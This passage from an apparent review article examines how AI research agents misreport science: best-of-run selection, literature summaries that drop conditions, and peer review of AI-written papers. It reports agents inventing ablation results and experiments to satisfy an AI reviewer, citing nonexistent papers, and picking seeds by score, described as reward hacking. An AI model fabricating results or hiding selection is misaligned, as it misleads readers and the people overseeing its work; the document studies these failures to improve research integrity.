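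The agents also broke rules unrelated to honesty. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, and both projects ended their early exploration far ahead of schedule, with more than half of the model budget unspent. One outside reviewing tool flagged that the results "hinge on n=1 cells", meaning that some conditions had only one run. Doing only one run prevents an agent from picking the best of several, but it also makes it impossible to tell a failed idea from an unlucky run.

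### Why the two studies might disagree

The most obvious difference is the goal. InnovationEval measured agents by how much they improved a score, so each extra run was another chance at a better submission. Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper that answered a question, and they allowed a negative answer. Their agents had to write a paper, so once the ideas had failed, a negative-results paper was the natural way to finish.

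The agents were still under some pressure to embellish, because they knew that the grading would follow conference standards and their own AI reviewer never accepted a draft. But that reviewer also asked for stronger experiments, and an inflated claim might only have drawn more criticism. The comparison that overturned the personas claim came after a reviewer demanded follow-up tests.

People may also have influenced the outcome. Kirgis and colleagues intervened three times, to fix a software fault, extend the deadline by 24 hours and ask for a more readable draft. They extended the deadline after the agents had submitted papers that the agents themselves rated below the bar, and the nine-hour test in the personas project took place during the extra day. The researchers did not tell the agents what to conclude in any of these interventions.

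The choice of model probably does not explain the honest reporting by itself. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's agent program, that agent also registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding. Meanwhile, all 15 papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for *Into the Unknown* conflicted with their code.

That last result suggests that the amount of misreporting found depends largely on what the people reading the logs are looking for. The judge in *Into the Unknown* counted any mismatch between paper and record, including an incorrect number of seeds. Kirgis and colleagues looked for misrepresentation that made a conclusion more compelling, so a paper with a few wrong settings could have passed their review. InnovationEval tested for selection more directly by removing it and measuring how much of the claimed gain had depended on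 it.

The two studies are too small to show which of these differences mattered. InnovationEval has so far used one technique as its target, and Kirgis and colleagues had three full runs, plus two pilots without extended reasoning. If agents in their setting misrepresented results half the time, three runs would still all be clean one time in eight. A better test would give the same model the same problem twice, once with a score to maximize and once as an open question, and have the same people check both sets of logs.

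### Improvements that were not improvements

Agents can also misjudge their results long before they write them up. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 119 existing runs on 12 tasks. The tasks covered further training of language models, chip design and the nanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

Their method links what an agent stated to the actions that tested it. A language model extracts the statements and actions, but it must quote the record exactly, and a program discards any quotation that does not appear in the record. To decide whether an action tested a particular statement, the model answers the same closed question three times, and the majority answer is used. Only the output of something the agent ran can support or contradict a statement, so an agent's own report that a test went well does not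 count as evidence.

Shi and colleagues compared the results that agents had read as improvements with the logged scores. In the speedrun, only 16% of them beat the run's best result so far, and in chip design 29% did. The agents still based later work on 91% of the supposed improvements in the speedrun and 52% in chip design. So at least 75% of them in the speedrun (91 − 16) and 23% in chip design (52 − 29) were used this way without being new bests.

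Beating the run's best result is a strict test, so these figures may make the agents look worse than they were. Suppose a run has reached 80 points, and the agent then tries a different idea that scores 74 and improves it to 77. The agent could reasonably call 77 an improvement, although it is not a new best. Building on a weaker result can also be a sensible way to explore.

A run with many false improvements can still end with a correct final score, but the paper's explanation of why the method works is more likely to be wrong than the score. If the agent kept ten changes because each seemed to help, and only two or three did, a paper that credits all ten would get the explanation wrong even if no one hid anything. In the detector project, the agent checked a result that suddenly looked better than expected, and that kind of check could prevent this error.

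### What a disclosure of selection should contain

Suppose an agent trains an old method and a new one 12 times each on three datasets. This invented table shows the scores:

| Dataset | Old method, mean of 12 runs | New method, mean of 12 runs | New method, best of 12 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0 | 60.2 | 61.8 |
| B | 71.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 |
| C | 45.0 | 45.3 | 47.0 |
| Average | 58.7 | 58.8 | 60.4 |

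The new method gains almost 1.8 points if the paper compares the last column with the first, but only about 0.1 if it compares the means. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the standard error of the 0.1-point gain is about 0.24 points, so there is no evidence that the new method is better.

An appendix note that "we report the best result per dataset" would be true but inadequate, because it omits the number of runs and someone who reads only the abstract would still think the gain is 1.8 points. An adequate statement would appear next to the claim and might read: "We report the best of 12 runs on each dataset. Averaged over all runs, the gain is 0.1 points (standard error 0.24)."

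The paper should also state whether the runs differed only in their seeds or also in their settings, which data the agent used to choose the best run, whether it fixed the rule for choosing beforehand, and whether the old method got as many attempts.

The count should include experiments that the agent abandoned or never looked at. In one example from Shi and colleagues, the agent launched 62 experiments, read the results of only 30, and drew a conclusion that it did not later withdraw. A paper that mentioned only those 30 would understate the search by about half.

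Giving the number of runs also lets readers judge whether a comparison could have detected a difference. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7(σ/δ)² runs of each method, where δ is the difference between the methods and σ is the standard deviation between runs. A difference of one standard deviation needs about 16 runs of each, and half a standard deviation needs about 63. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, similarly estimates that on its own task, detecting the effect of a model upgrade would take about 21 runs of each version, and telling the agents apart on one model would take roughly 39 to 113.

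A selected result also needs a score on new data. In the same study, the agents tuned their work on data from one year, and their gains shrank by two thirds on data from a later year.

Disclosing the selection doesn't make it good practice. Shi and colleagues count picking a seed by its score as reward hacking, and they judge this from the agent's actions alone, so an agent that admits it in the paper gets the same mark as one that doesn't. Disclosure still matters a lot to readers, because they can discount a best-of-12 score only if they know how it was chosen.

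Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can also report whole papers selectively, by submitting many AI-written papers for blind review and announcing only the acceptances. The AI Scientist v2's developers did disclose how many they submitted. Reviewers at a 2025 workshop assessed three of its manuscripts and scored one above the acceptance threshold.

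## Literature reports that drop the conditions of a finding

Many AI research tools search the literature instead of running experiments, then write a report, usually with citations, on what other people found. A common fault in these reports is claim smoothing, which means leaving out the qualifications attached to a finding.

In a trial of youths with type 2 diabetes, some of whom also took metformin or basal insulin, a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo through 26 weeks. The drug had no effect on body mass index (BMI). A summary generated by the language model LLaMA 3.3 70B described dulaglutide as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in youths with type 2 diabetes. The summary kept the population but dropped the dose, the period, the placebo, the other medicines and the lack of effect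 on BMI. It also added "safe", although the trial's stated conclusion does not mention safety.

This sentence would probably pass a citation check, because the trial did find an improvement. But the result covers only six months, and a doctor planning years of treatment might take the sentence as evidence about long-term use.

### Summaries of single papers

The dulaglutide example comes from Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most summarized abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

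The researchers counted a text as generalized if its results included a statement about a whole category without a quantity ("statins reduce cardiovascular events"), a finding in the present tense, or a recommendation. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already met this definition. The newer models' summaries of the same abstracts met it more often:

| Model | Generalized summaries, simple request (of 100) | Generalized summaries, told to avoid inaccuracies (of 100) |
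|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to overgeneralize, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Over all the abstracts, the request raised the odds of a generalized conclusion by a factor of 1.9. The researchers speculate that telling a model to avoid inaccuracies may backfire, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. A simpler possible explanation is that the request did not specify which details to keep.

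Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude because its summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. That is weak support for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which generalized in only one fewer summary than ChatGPT-4.5. They treat ChatGPT-4.5's difference from the abstracts as significant (p = 0.047) and Claude's as not (p = 0.064), but neither p-value is below their corrected threshold of 0.025.

The researchers compared the models with experts who summarize medical articles for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek summarized the same 100 articles, and the odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The difference in probability is smaller than the difference in odds. If 20% of the experts' summaries were generalized, for example, about 55% of the models' would be, which is less than three times as many.

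Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reported that versions of ChatGPT, Llama and DeepSeek were five times more likely than human experts to oversimplify. Llama was not in that comparison, so the news story also overgeneralized the finding. The experts, from *Journal Watch*, are a demanding standard, and a university press office might have oversimplified more than they did.

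### How SMOOTHSCORE grades a claim

A research report may draw on dozens of documents that disagree. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, October 2026) introduced SMOOTHSCORE, a method for measuring smoothing in such reports. In the paper, a smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several pieces of evidence that has support from some of them but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants.

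First, a language model extracts the report's main conclusions, typically four to eight, along with any hedges. For each conclusion, it then searches the full text of every document the report cites, once for supporting evidence and once for anything a skeptic would raise. The model groups the results by topic, so that findings on the same point are side by side. Finally GPT-5, the judge, decides how small a change would make the claim faithful to the evidence:

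| Score | Smallest sufficient change |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat that leaves the conclusion standing |
| 3 | Change the scope, certainty or comparison, so that a reader would conclude something materially different |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially or present it as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

One report addressed whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, would become the main way to improve reasoning models. The report claimed that this method "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training", especially when a program can verify the answers.

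The two searches found 61 items supporting the claim and 77 that counted against it or limited it. In one of the supporting items, a model's score in a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of training. Among the 77 was a model that learned to reason well from only 1,000 examples without such training. For tasks with checkable answers, the judge received 31 items in favor and 9 against. If each item appears under only one topic, the other topics had 30 in favor and 68 against.

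The judge nevertheless gave the claim a 2. It is instructed not to infer a balance of evidence from the number of items, and the phrase "a mainstream component" allows for other methods to succeed. The claim needed only a caveat that the approach depends on a reliable way to verify answers. A claim that reinforcement learning would replace the alternatives would presumably have scored worse on the same evidence.

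Another report claimed that generating images as sequences of tokens, as language models do with text, looked more promising than building on Stable Diffusion, which uses a different method called diffusion. One of its sources, the paper on the token-based model Emu3, found that people preferred Emu3's images to those of a Stable Diffusion model. But Emu3 scored lower on an automated test in the same paper, and other cited studies found that diffusion or hybrid methods scaled better. The judge gave this claim a 4. A checker who only looked for a supporting passage in the Emu3 paper would have found one and missed the contrary evidence.

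### How often the agents smooth

Singha Roy and colleagues scored 5,674 claims by seven systems on questions from four benchmarks. The largest benchmark, ResearcherBench, has 65 questions about AI research:

| System | Average score | Claims scoring 3 or more | Claims scoring 4 or 5 | Cited pages opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.93 | 27% | 2% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.95 | 29% | 3% | 19% |
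| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.36 | 52% | 4% | 1% |
| QUEST | 2.50 | 55% | 12% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.52 | 60% | 6% | 2% |
| DR Tulu | 2.57 | 61% | 7% | under 1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 3.27 | 93% | 35% | not visible |

The GPT and Claude models used ordinary web search, while the other three were dedicated research agents. The results on the other benchmarks were similar. Between 23% and 32% of claims from Luna and Sol were at 3 or more, compared with 85% to 92% of claims from Gemini.

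To check GPT-5's judging, two of the researchers scored 73 claims without knowing which system had written each. GPT-5 gave the same score as the first researcher for 56% of the claims and was within one point for 93%. The two researchers agreed with each other only slightly more often (58% and 96%). This is reasonable agreement for a subjective task, although comparing GPT-5 with outside experts would have been a stronger test than comparing it with the people who designed the method.

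The rates in the table may be too high. The first researcher gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that GPT-5 scored that high. GPT-5 also exaggerated the differences between systems. Its average scores for Luna and Gemini were 1.33 points apart, while the researcher's were 0.75 points apart. Luna and GPT-5 are both OpenAI models, so favoritism is a possible explanation.

The order of the systems is more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, used as alternative judges, ranked the three systems in this check (Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini) in the same order as GPT-5 and the researcher. But both gave much lower scores, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave even Luna an average of 2.88. The check did not include Sol, QUEST or the newer Claude models. The paper also gives two values, 0.62 and 0.68, for the same measure of agreement between GPT-5 and the first researcher.

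### Citing pages without opening them

Luna opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited on ResearcherBench, and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the pages it cited. It worked mostly from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters and are usually too short to include a study's limitations.

The paper's main text concludes that Claude Sonnet 5 "engages even less", because it opened only 34 of 1,458 cited pages. According to an appendix, however, Anthropic's search tool returns page content in encrypted form, so the researchers could not see how much text Sonnet 5 received without opening a page. Given this condition, which the main text's conclusion omits, the figures don't show which model read more.

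QUEST opened 74% of the pages it cited but still dropped the conditions of findings about as much as Sonnet 5. When QUEST visits a page, a second model reads the text and passes on only an extract related to what QUEST was looking for, so the qualifications may never reach QUEST.

The best evidence comes from an experiment in which Luna and Sonnet 5 answered 61 of the questions again. In some versions, they received the full text of the documents they had originally cited. In some, they also received instructions to state the conditions of each result, report disagreements, and avoid combining findings into a stronger conclusion than the sources establish. The table shows the share of claims scoring 3 or more:

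| Version | Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

The combination removed more than half of the serious smoothing in both models. Some of this improvement was to be expected, because the instructions describe much the same faults that the judge looks for. Still, they helped, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee's general request for accuracy had backfired. The models and tasks differed, but it seems sensible to tell a model what to preserve instead of just telling it to be accurate.

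Agents that can read only a paper's abstract may miss the author's caution. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026) found that in some fields a language model interpreted a paper's main result as stronger from the abstract than from the discussion section. The study used one model and journals from a single publisher. Abstracts may also be getting less cautious. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging language in machine-learning and language-processing abstracts fell by 22.8% after language models came into use, though this does not prove that the models caused the decline.

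### Other tests of newer models

A test that counts only false statements can miss omissions. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested models on questions about research into microbes and cancer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro distorted nothing in 75 answers, but they often left out information, more so than the smaller models did.

*Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026) compares conclusions written by AI with those of Cochrane reviews, which are rigorous summaries of medical evidence. The study splits each conclusion into single facts and calculates an F1 score, which falls if the AI's version contains unsupported facts or misses facts in the review. With the Cochrane reviews blocked, the best of eight systems scored 0.337 out of 1. Consumer tools such as Google AI Overview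 could find the reviews but scored only 0.361 to 0.522. *AI Is Already Giving Medical Conclusions. Are They Any Good?* (Jung, 2026) lists preserving uncertainty among the requirements of a good synthesis, but the F1 score does not measure it separately, and a missing condition can lower the score as much as a missing main finding.

Neither study repeats Peters and Chin-Yee's test, so their finding that newer models generalize more than older ones applies only to models available by March 2025.

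### When an omission misleads

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch responds to Peters and Chin-Yee that what counts as a mistake in a summary depends on the summary's purpose. Peters and Chin-Yee partly accept this point. They acknowledge that broad statements can be justified and useful, and they measured only whether a summary made broader claims than its source.

In one of Peters and Chin-Yee's examples, an abstract reported that among adults with obesity, bariatric surgery "was associated" with less obesity-related cancer. DeepSeek changed this to "is associated" but still mentioned adults with obesity. They list this as an overgeneralization, although the change of tense seems unlikely to affect a patient's or doctor's decision.

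A better test counts an omission as misleading if restoring the missing condition would change what the reader concludes or does. SMOOTHSCORE makes nearly the same distinction between a score of 2, where the conclusion holds with a caveat, and a score of 3, where the reader would reach a materially different conclusion. The share of claims it scores 3 or higher is therefore a better estimate of misleading omissions than a count of generalized sentences.

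In the dulaglutide summary, the trial's 26-week length easily passes this test, because a doctor considering long-term treatment would want other evidence if she knew it. The lack of effect on BMI matters if she also hopes the patient will lose weight. The dose probably doesn't matter, since she would look it up before prescribing.

How broadly people interpret a finding stated without its conditions depends on who is reading. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people to rate findings in different wordings. Laypeople thought that unqualified statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" applied more broadly than most scientists did. The researchers had predicted that laypeople would give the highest ratings, but ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated the statements as broader still. A sentence that a specialist reads with the usual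 reservations may therefore mislead a patient, and a model may judge poorly whether its own wording is too broad.

Some evidence from shopping suggests that AI summaries change what people intend to do. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* describes an experiment with 70 people. Those who read original product reviews said they would buy the product in 52% of cases, compared with 84% for those who read AI summaries. The summaries may have differed from the reviews in ways other than leaving things out, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of omissions. A direct test would show people the same scientific finding with and without one of its conditions and ask what they would do.

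Keeping the important conditions in a summary often takes little space. The model's dulaglutide summary would have been only five words longer if it had read, "In youths with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks but did not affect BMI." Keeping every condition, however, could make a summary as hard to read as the heavily hedged papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

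## What peer reviewers can check, and what they now ask for

Peer reviewers are often the last people to examine a paper closely before publication, so in principle they could stop a misreport before it spreads. Several AI-written papers have gone through peer review. For one of them, the developers also checked the code and published their findings with a summary of the reviews, so readers can see what the reviewers missed.

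### Three papers at a workshop

In 2025, the developers of The AI Scientist submitted three of its papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", a workshop on negative and unexpected results at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the reviewers knew that 3 of the 43 submissions came from an AI system, but not which ones. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, above the average acceptance threshold, and the other two scored below it.

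The developers then withdrew the successful paper, as they had agreed with the organizers beforehand. The organizers therefore skipped the meta-review, a final step in which they could still have rejected it. They said they would very likely have accepted it. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference. Yamada and colleagues described the system and the experiment in *Nature* in March 2026.

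People had filtered the papers heavily before the reviewers saw them. Yamada and colleagues, who developed the system, explain in their technical report, *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), that it proposed about 40 ideas in two batches and that people picked three. The system carried out each idea several times with different seeds, and people chose the best manuscript for each, based partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea. Nobody edited the text, code or figures of the chosen papers.

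The developers compare this selection to a professor deciding which students' work is ready to submit. The comparison is reasonable, but the scores describe only the best papers in a batch. According to the technical report, the experiment could show only whether the system can produce at least one passing paper, not how often it does.

### What the code check found

The successful paper used made-up arithmetic expressions to test a way of training a neural network to handle new combinations of familiar parts. The method did not help, and the paper reported this. When the developers examined the code, they found that the training and test sets overlapped by about 57%.

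An overlap like this can hide a real improvement. Suppose 57% of the test expressions also appear in the training set and the network has memorized them. If the method raised accuracy on new expressions by 10 points, the overall score would rise by only 4.3 points (0.43 × 10), which is easy to miss among chance differences between runs. The overlap therefore weakens the paper's negative conclusion.

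The paper also described its method misleadingly, and the reviewers apparently judged a method that the system had not run. The network reads an expression one symbol at a time, turns each symbol into a list of numbers called an embedding, and keeps a running memory called the hidden state. The system had penalized large changes between successive embeddings. The developers warned that readers might think the penalty applied to the hidden states, and the published review does describe the method that way. According to the developers' summary, all the reviewers asked why penalizing changes between "successive hidden states" should help.

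The reviewers could have caught two other errors without any code. One caption misinterpreted the validation loss (the error on the validation set), and one figure contradicted the text by showing one type of network clearly outperforming another. The summary of the reviews doesn't mention either error, or the overlap, which a reader of the manuscript had little chance of noticing.

### Carl's acceptances

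Carl is a research agent from the startup Autoscience. Buntz (2025) reports in *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper* that ICLR workshops accepted three of Carl's four submissions, and later a full-length paper. Autoscience argued that this was a better record than Sakana AI's one in three, and that Carl's papers had also passed a meta-review.

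The two rates are hard to compare. AI News (2025) reports that Carl's papers went to the Tiny Papers track. In a footnote, Sakana AI describes an unnamed group, almost certainly Autoscience, that submitted to the same track. According to Sakana AI, people in that group wrote the related-work section, polished the language and edited the citations. The reviewers recommended rejection on average, but the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. Sakana AI is a competitor with an interest in this comparison, but it bases these points on the group's own technical report and published reviews.

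Autoscience says that people changed only citations and formatting in the full-length paper. Buntz does not report how many papers Carl had written before the company chose which to submit, and the acceptance rate means little without that number.

The full-length paper reports that a simple classifier could predict with 93.1% accuracy whether a language model would refuse a request. A reviewer might ask what share of the requests the model refused, because if it refused 90% of them, always guessing "refusal" would be right 90% of the time. A reader can notice from the text alone that a detail like this is missing, but has to trust the author's answer.

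### Why a false ablation passes

The result of an ablation, a test with one component removed, is particularly easy to invent. Suppose a paper reports 84.1% accuracy for a new method, 81.6% without component A and 83.0% without component B, but the agent never ran the last test. The 83.0% is plausible and agrees with the text. A reviewer can compare the main result with published scores on the same dataset, but nobody else has tested this method without component B. The reviewer would have to search the record for that test, or run it, to discover that the result was invented.

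*Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at the University of Tokyo on top of The AI Scientist v2. The system starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve the method. An AI reviewer comments on each draft, and a writing agent revises it. During development, the team saw that when the reviewer commented that the paper needed more thorough ablation studies, the writing agent often made some up, and the review score improved.

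The researchers told the agent not to invent data or results if a comment called for an experiment it could not do. They also gave it structured summaries of the real experiments, which described each setting and its outcome in detail. The summaries mattered more, because the agent still tended to invent results when it had the instruction but too little information about what had happened. Separately, a program converted the ablation results directly into tables, which greatly reduced copying errors.

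None of this prevented misreporting. The researchers generated six papers from each of three published ones, selected the best from each set, and compared those three with the code and results. At least two of them described secondary experiments that the system had never run. The third described a processing step that was optional in the code and that the system had not used. Two of the papers also described things in their figures that the figures do not show.

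The invented experiments were in the ablations and further analyses, where the researchers think even human reviewers might overlook them. None of the models in the three papers were trained on test data, and the papers cited only real works. Earlier in development, the writing agent had sometimes added nonexistent papers to its bibliography, so the researchers made it fetch new references from a database.

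Another fault they found would be hard to notice even if the paper described the method accurately. One task was to distinguish images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The standard test program processes the images in batches that each contain only known or only unknown categories. The agent wrote code that normalized the results within each batch, so an image's score depended on others from its own group, and the apparent improvement was false. A reviewer who read that the method normalizes within batches would also need to know how the batches were put together, and authors usually leave that detail in the code.

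### What AI reviewers measure

AI reviewers have the same problem if they read only the manuscript. Miyai and colleagues submitted papers from an earlier version of their system to Agents4Science, a conference where AI systems are the main authors and review the papers. The conference rejected them. The AI reviewers criticized the small improvements, modest novelty, lack of comparisons with other methods and thin theory, but listed the comprehensive ablation studies as a strength. That praise may have been deserved, but the reviewers couldn't tell whether the experiments were real.

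The researchers also scored all 18 of their generated papers with DeepReviewer, a model trained to assess papers as an expert would. In one group of six, the paper they had selected scored 6 out of 10, while others scored 6.25 and 6.5. The higher-scoring papers contained more invented numbers and claims. A higher score therefore doesn't always mean a more faithful paper, though this sample is too small to show that AI reviewers generally give higher scores to papers with more invented content.

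Yamada and colleagues tested their Automated Reviewer on a much larger scale. It combines five AI reviews into a decision to accept or reject, which the researchers compared with the decisions ICLR had actually made. The human figures come from an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS, in 2021 that measured how well reviewers agreed with one another:

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it would accept | Accepted papers it would reject |
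|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2017–2024 | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated Reviewer, papers from 2025 | 66% | 52% | 17% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer would also accept and the share of rejected papers that it would also reject. For the 2025 papers, these shares are 83% and 48%, which average about 66%. The 2025 decisions could not have been in the model's training data, so they are the fairer test.

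Sakana AI concludes that the Automated Reviewer "matches human performance". That is true of its balanced accuracy, but it makes the opposite kind of mistake from human reviewers, mostly accepting papers that the conference rejected. If a conference accepted 32 of 100 papers, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 27 of those and about 35 of the other 68, so as a filter it would let through more rejected papers than accepted ones.

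Even perfect balanced accuracy would not show whether the papers are true, because it measures agreement with past decisions, which people made mostly by reading manuscripts. If the human reviewers missed an invented ablation, a model that predicted their decisions perfectly would miss it too. Yamada and colleagues' finding that newer language models write better papers calls for the same caution, because the Automated Reviewer scored the papers. They may have become more accurate, or just more like papers that conferences accept.

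Luo and colleagues' AI auditor found far more faults when it had the logs and code as well as the paper. Miyai and colleagues call for AI reviewers that can read code and result files.

### What authors must declare

NeurIPS requires a checklist with every submission. It covers the paper's claims, limitations, reproducibility, and access to data and code. Recent versions also include questions about whether error bars are standard deviations or standard errors, and whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments, for example on failed runs. The last question could expose selective reporting, since an author who ran a method 20 times and reported one run would have to disclose the extra computing or answer falsely.

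Under its guidelines, NeurIPS rejects any paper without a checklist before sending it to review. A false answer on the checklist, however, gets through unless a reviewer notices that it conflicts with the paper. NeurIPS (2026) describes the checklist in its handbook as a way to help authors reflect on their work, and it probably does help honest authors who have forgotten something. If an agent fills it in using only the manuscript, the answers will repeat any errors in the manuscript.

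Under the handbook's separate rule on AI, authors should describe how they used agents or language models to implement a method if this was "an important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". They need not mention basic help with code. The rule could reveal an agent's role in the experiments, but not a result the agent left out. It is also open to interpretation, because an author could argue that agents have become standard. Reviewers can't easily check what authors report either.

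An earlier NeurIPS policy, for 2025, exempts language models used only for writing or editing, provided that they don't affect the method, rigor or originality of the research. But an agent can drop a condition or make a claim too broad while writing or editing. An author who lets a model rewrite the results section might consider this exempt and never compare the new version with the old. The policy does make authors fully responsible for everything in the paper, whatever tools they used.

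NeurIPS encourages authors to upload code but does not require it. The handbook lists training and evaluation code and software dependencies, but not logs of abandoned attempts. Someone who read this code could find an overlap between training and test data. It would be harder to tell whether the agent had run a method once or 20 times, since the script can be the same in both cases.

REFORMS is a 32-question checklist from 2024 for studies that use machine learning to answer scientific questions. Some of its questions are about leakage between training and test data, so the checklist might have prompted someone to look for the 57% overlap. But authors answer the questions themselves, so a journal would still need someone to compare the answers with the code.

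A rule of the preprint server arXiv kept Claude off the author list of Schwartz's physics paper. The rule ensures that a person is answerable for each paper, but it would not catch a missing temperature or a wrong threshold, because arXiv's moderators screen submissions without peer-reviewing them.

Conferences have also made it easier to report failure. NeurIPS now has a category for papers whose main contribution is a negative result, though it holds them to a high standard. Researchers whose experiments fail therefore have an alternative to presenting them as successes.

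### The duties of human authors

Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026) report in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that most scientific journals also refuse to list AI systems as authors. They argue for keeping this rule even if an agent does nearly all the work, because someone must be morally responsible for the paper and current agents cannot be. The people who use an agent then have a duty to oversee it, disclose what it did, and answer for the research after publication.

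An author overseeing an AI agent could catch almost any discrepancy between the paper and the record by comparing the two. Resnik and colleagues advise treating the agent like a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who will make mistakes and need critical feedback. They suggest that if an agent has done a project almost alone, a person could still audit the data or repeat some of the experiments, but they prefer people to be involved from the start.

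They want disclosure to be more specific than under the NeurIPS rule, including the system's name, version and training data, and whether it designed or carried out the experiments. This would help readers see where problems are likely, but not how many runs the agent had discarded. They also suggest giving each agent a tracking number, like the serial number of a microscope, so that other researchers can see whether a system tends to make particular errors. Updates complicate this because it isn't clear when an updated agent becomes a different one.

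One objection is that close supervision takes so much work that it defeats the purpose of using an agent. Resnik and colleagues reply that researchers should not sacrifice rigor and accountability for efficiency. Schwartz's project partly supports this, because he checked thoroughly and still saved a lot of time, though he was an expert in the subject.

Other companies may find it harder to check every paper. Autoscience's founder told Buntz that his company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read. Resnik and colleagues consider it reckless to use AI for research without reviewing its output, and recklessness can be enough for a finding of research misconduct under American rules. An author who submitted an invented result without reading the paper would clearly be at risk of such a finding.

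An author who reads the paper carefully but never opens the logs is a harder case. This author has in one sense reviewed the output, but could still have missed every false ablation in it. Resnik and colleagues acknowledge that charging a scientist over an agent's fabrication would be unprecedented, and that authorities need to clarify the difference between reckless and negligent use.

Nobody routinely verifies that authors have fulfilled these duties. An investigation normally begins after someone finds a problem, and a reader without the record may never find one. The Hastings Center's *AI Agents Are Transforming Science Research* suggests that research institutions may need new roles such as AI-validation specialists. Such a specialist could read confidential logs before a paper is submitted, but would work for an institution that benefits when its papers are published.

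### Asking authors to attack their own claims

Reviewers can learn from logs what an agent did, but not whether another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, illustrate this with an American health survey from 2017–2018. They told one agent to find evidence that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and another to find no correlation. Both agents could choose whom to include, how to weight them, what to adjust for and how to construct the measure of depression, as long as an epidemiologist could defend their choices.

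The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.023 to 0.068 points lower. The second found a change of +0.0005 points per 1 nmol/L, with an interval from −0.0050 to +0.0060, and concluded that there was no evidence of an association.

The two results are in different units and may be consistent, though Fa and Culjak call the conclusions conflicting. Per 10 nmol/L, the second interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so the second analysis was too imprecise to rule out such a small effect. Still, readers would take opposite messages from the two write-ups, and a reviewer who saw only one could not tell that someone had told the agent what to find. A disclosure of AI use should therefore include the agent's instructions as well as its name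 and version.

Fa and Culjak propose that every claim an agent draws from existing data should come with serious attempts to refute it. Authors would submit a runnable analysis package, and reviewers could use their own agent to try to refute the main claim. They argue that researchers have always known they should do such tests but preferred to spend the time on their next paper. An agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce the strongest objections just as easily.

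This is convincing for a survey dataset, where another analysis might take minutes, but less so for experiments that require training large models or running a furnace. Fa and Culjak themselves stress that re-analysing old data cannot replace a new experiment.

An agent could also report its refutation attempts selectively. It could make 20 and include only the ones its claim survived, so the reviewer would still need the logs to know how many there were. Reviewers' checks can also wrongly count against a sound claim. If a reviewer's agent runs 20 independent checks on a sound claim, each with a 5% chance of failing it, at least one will fail 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰). A conference would have to decide beforehand which checks count and what happens when one fails.

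### Who would read the logs?

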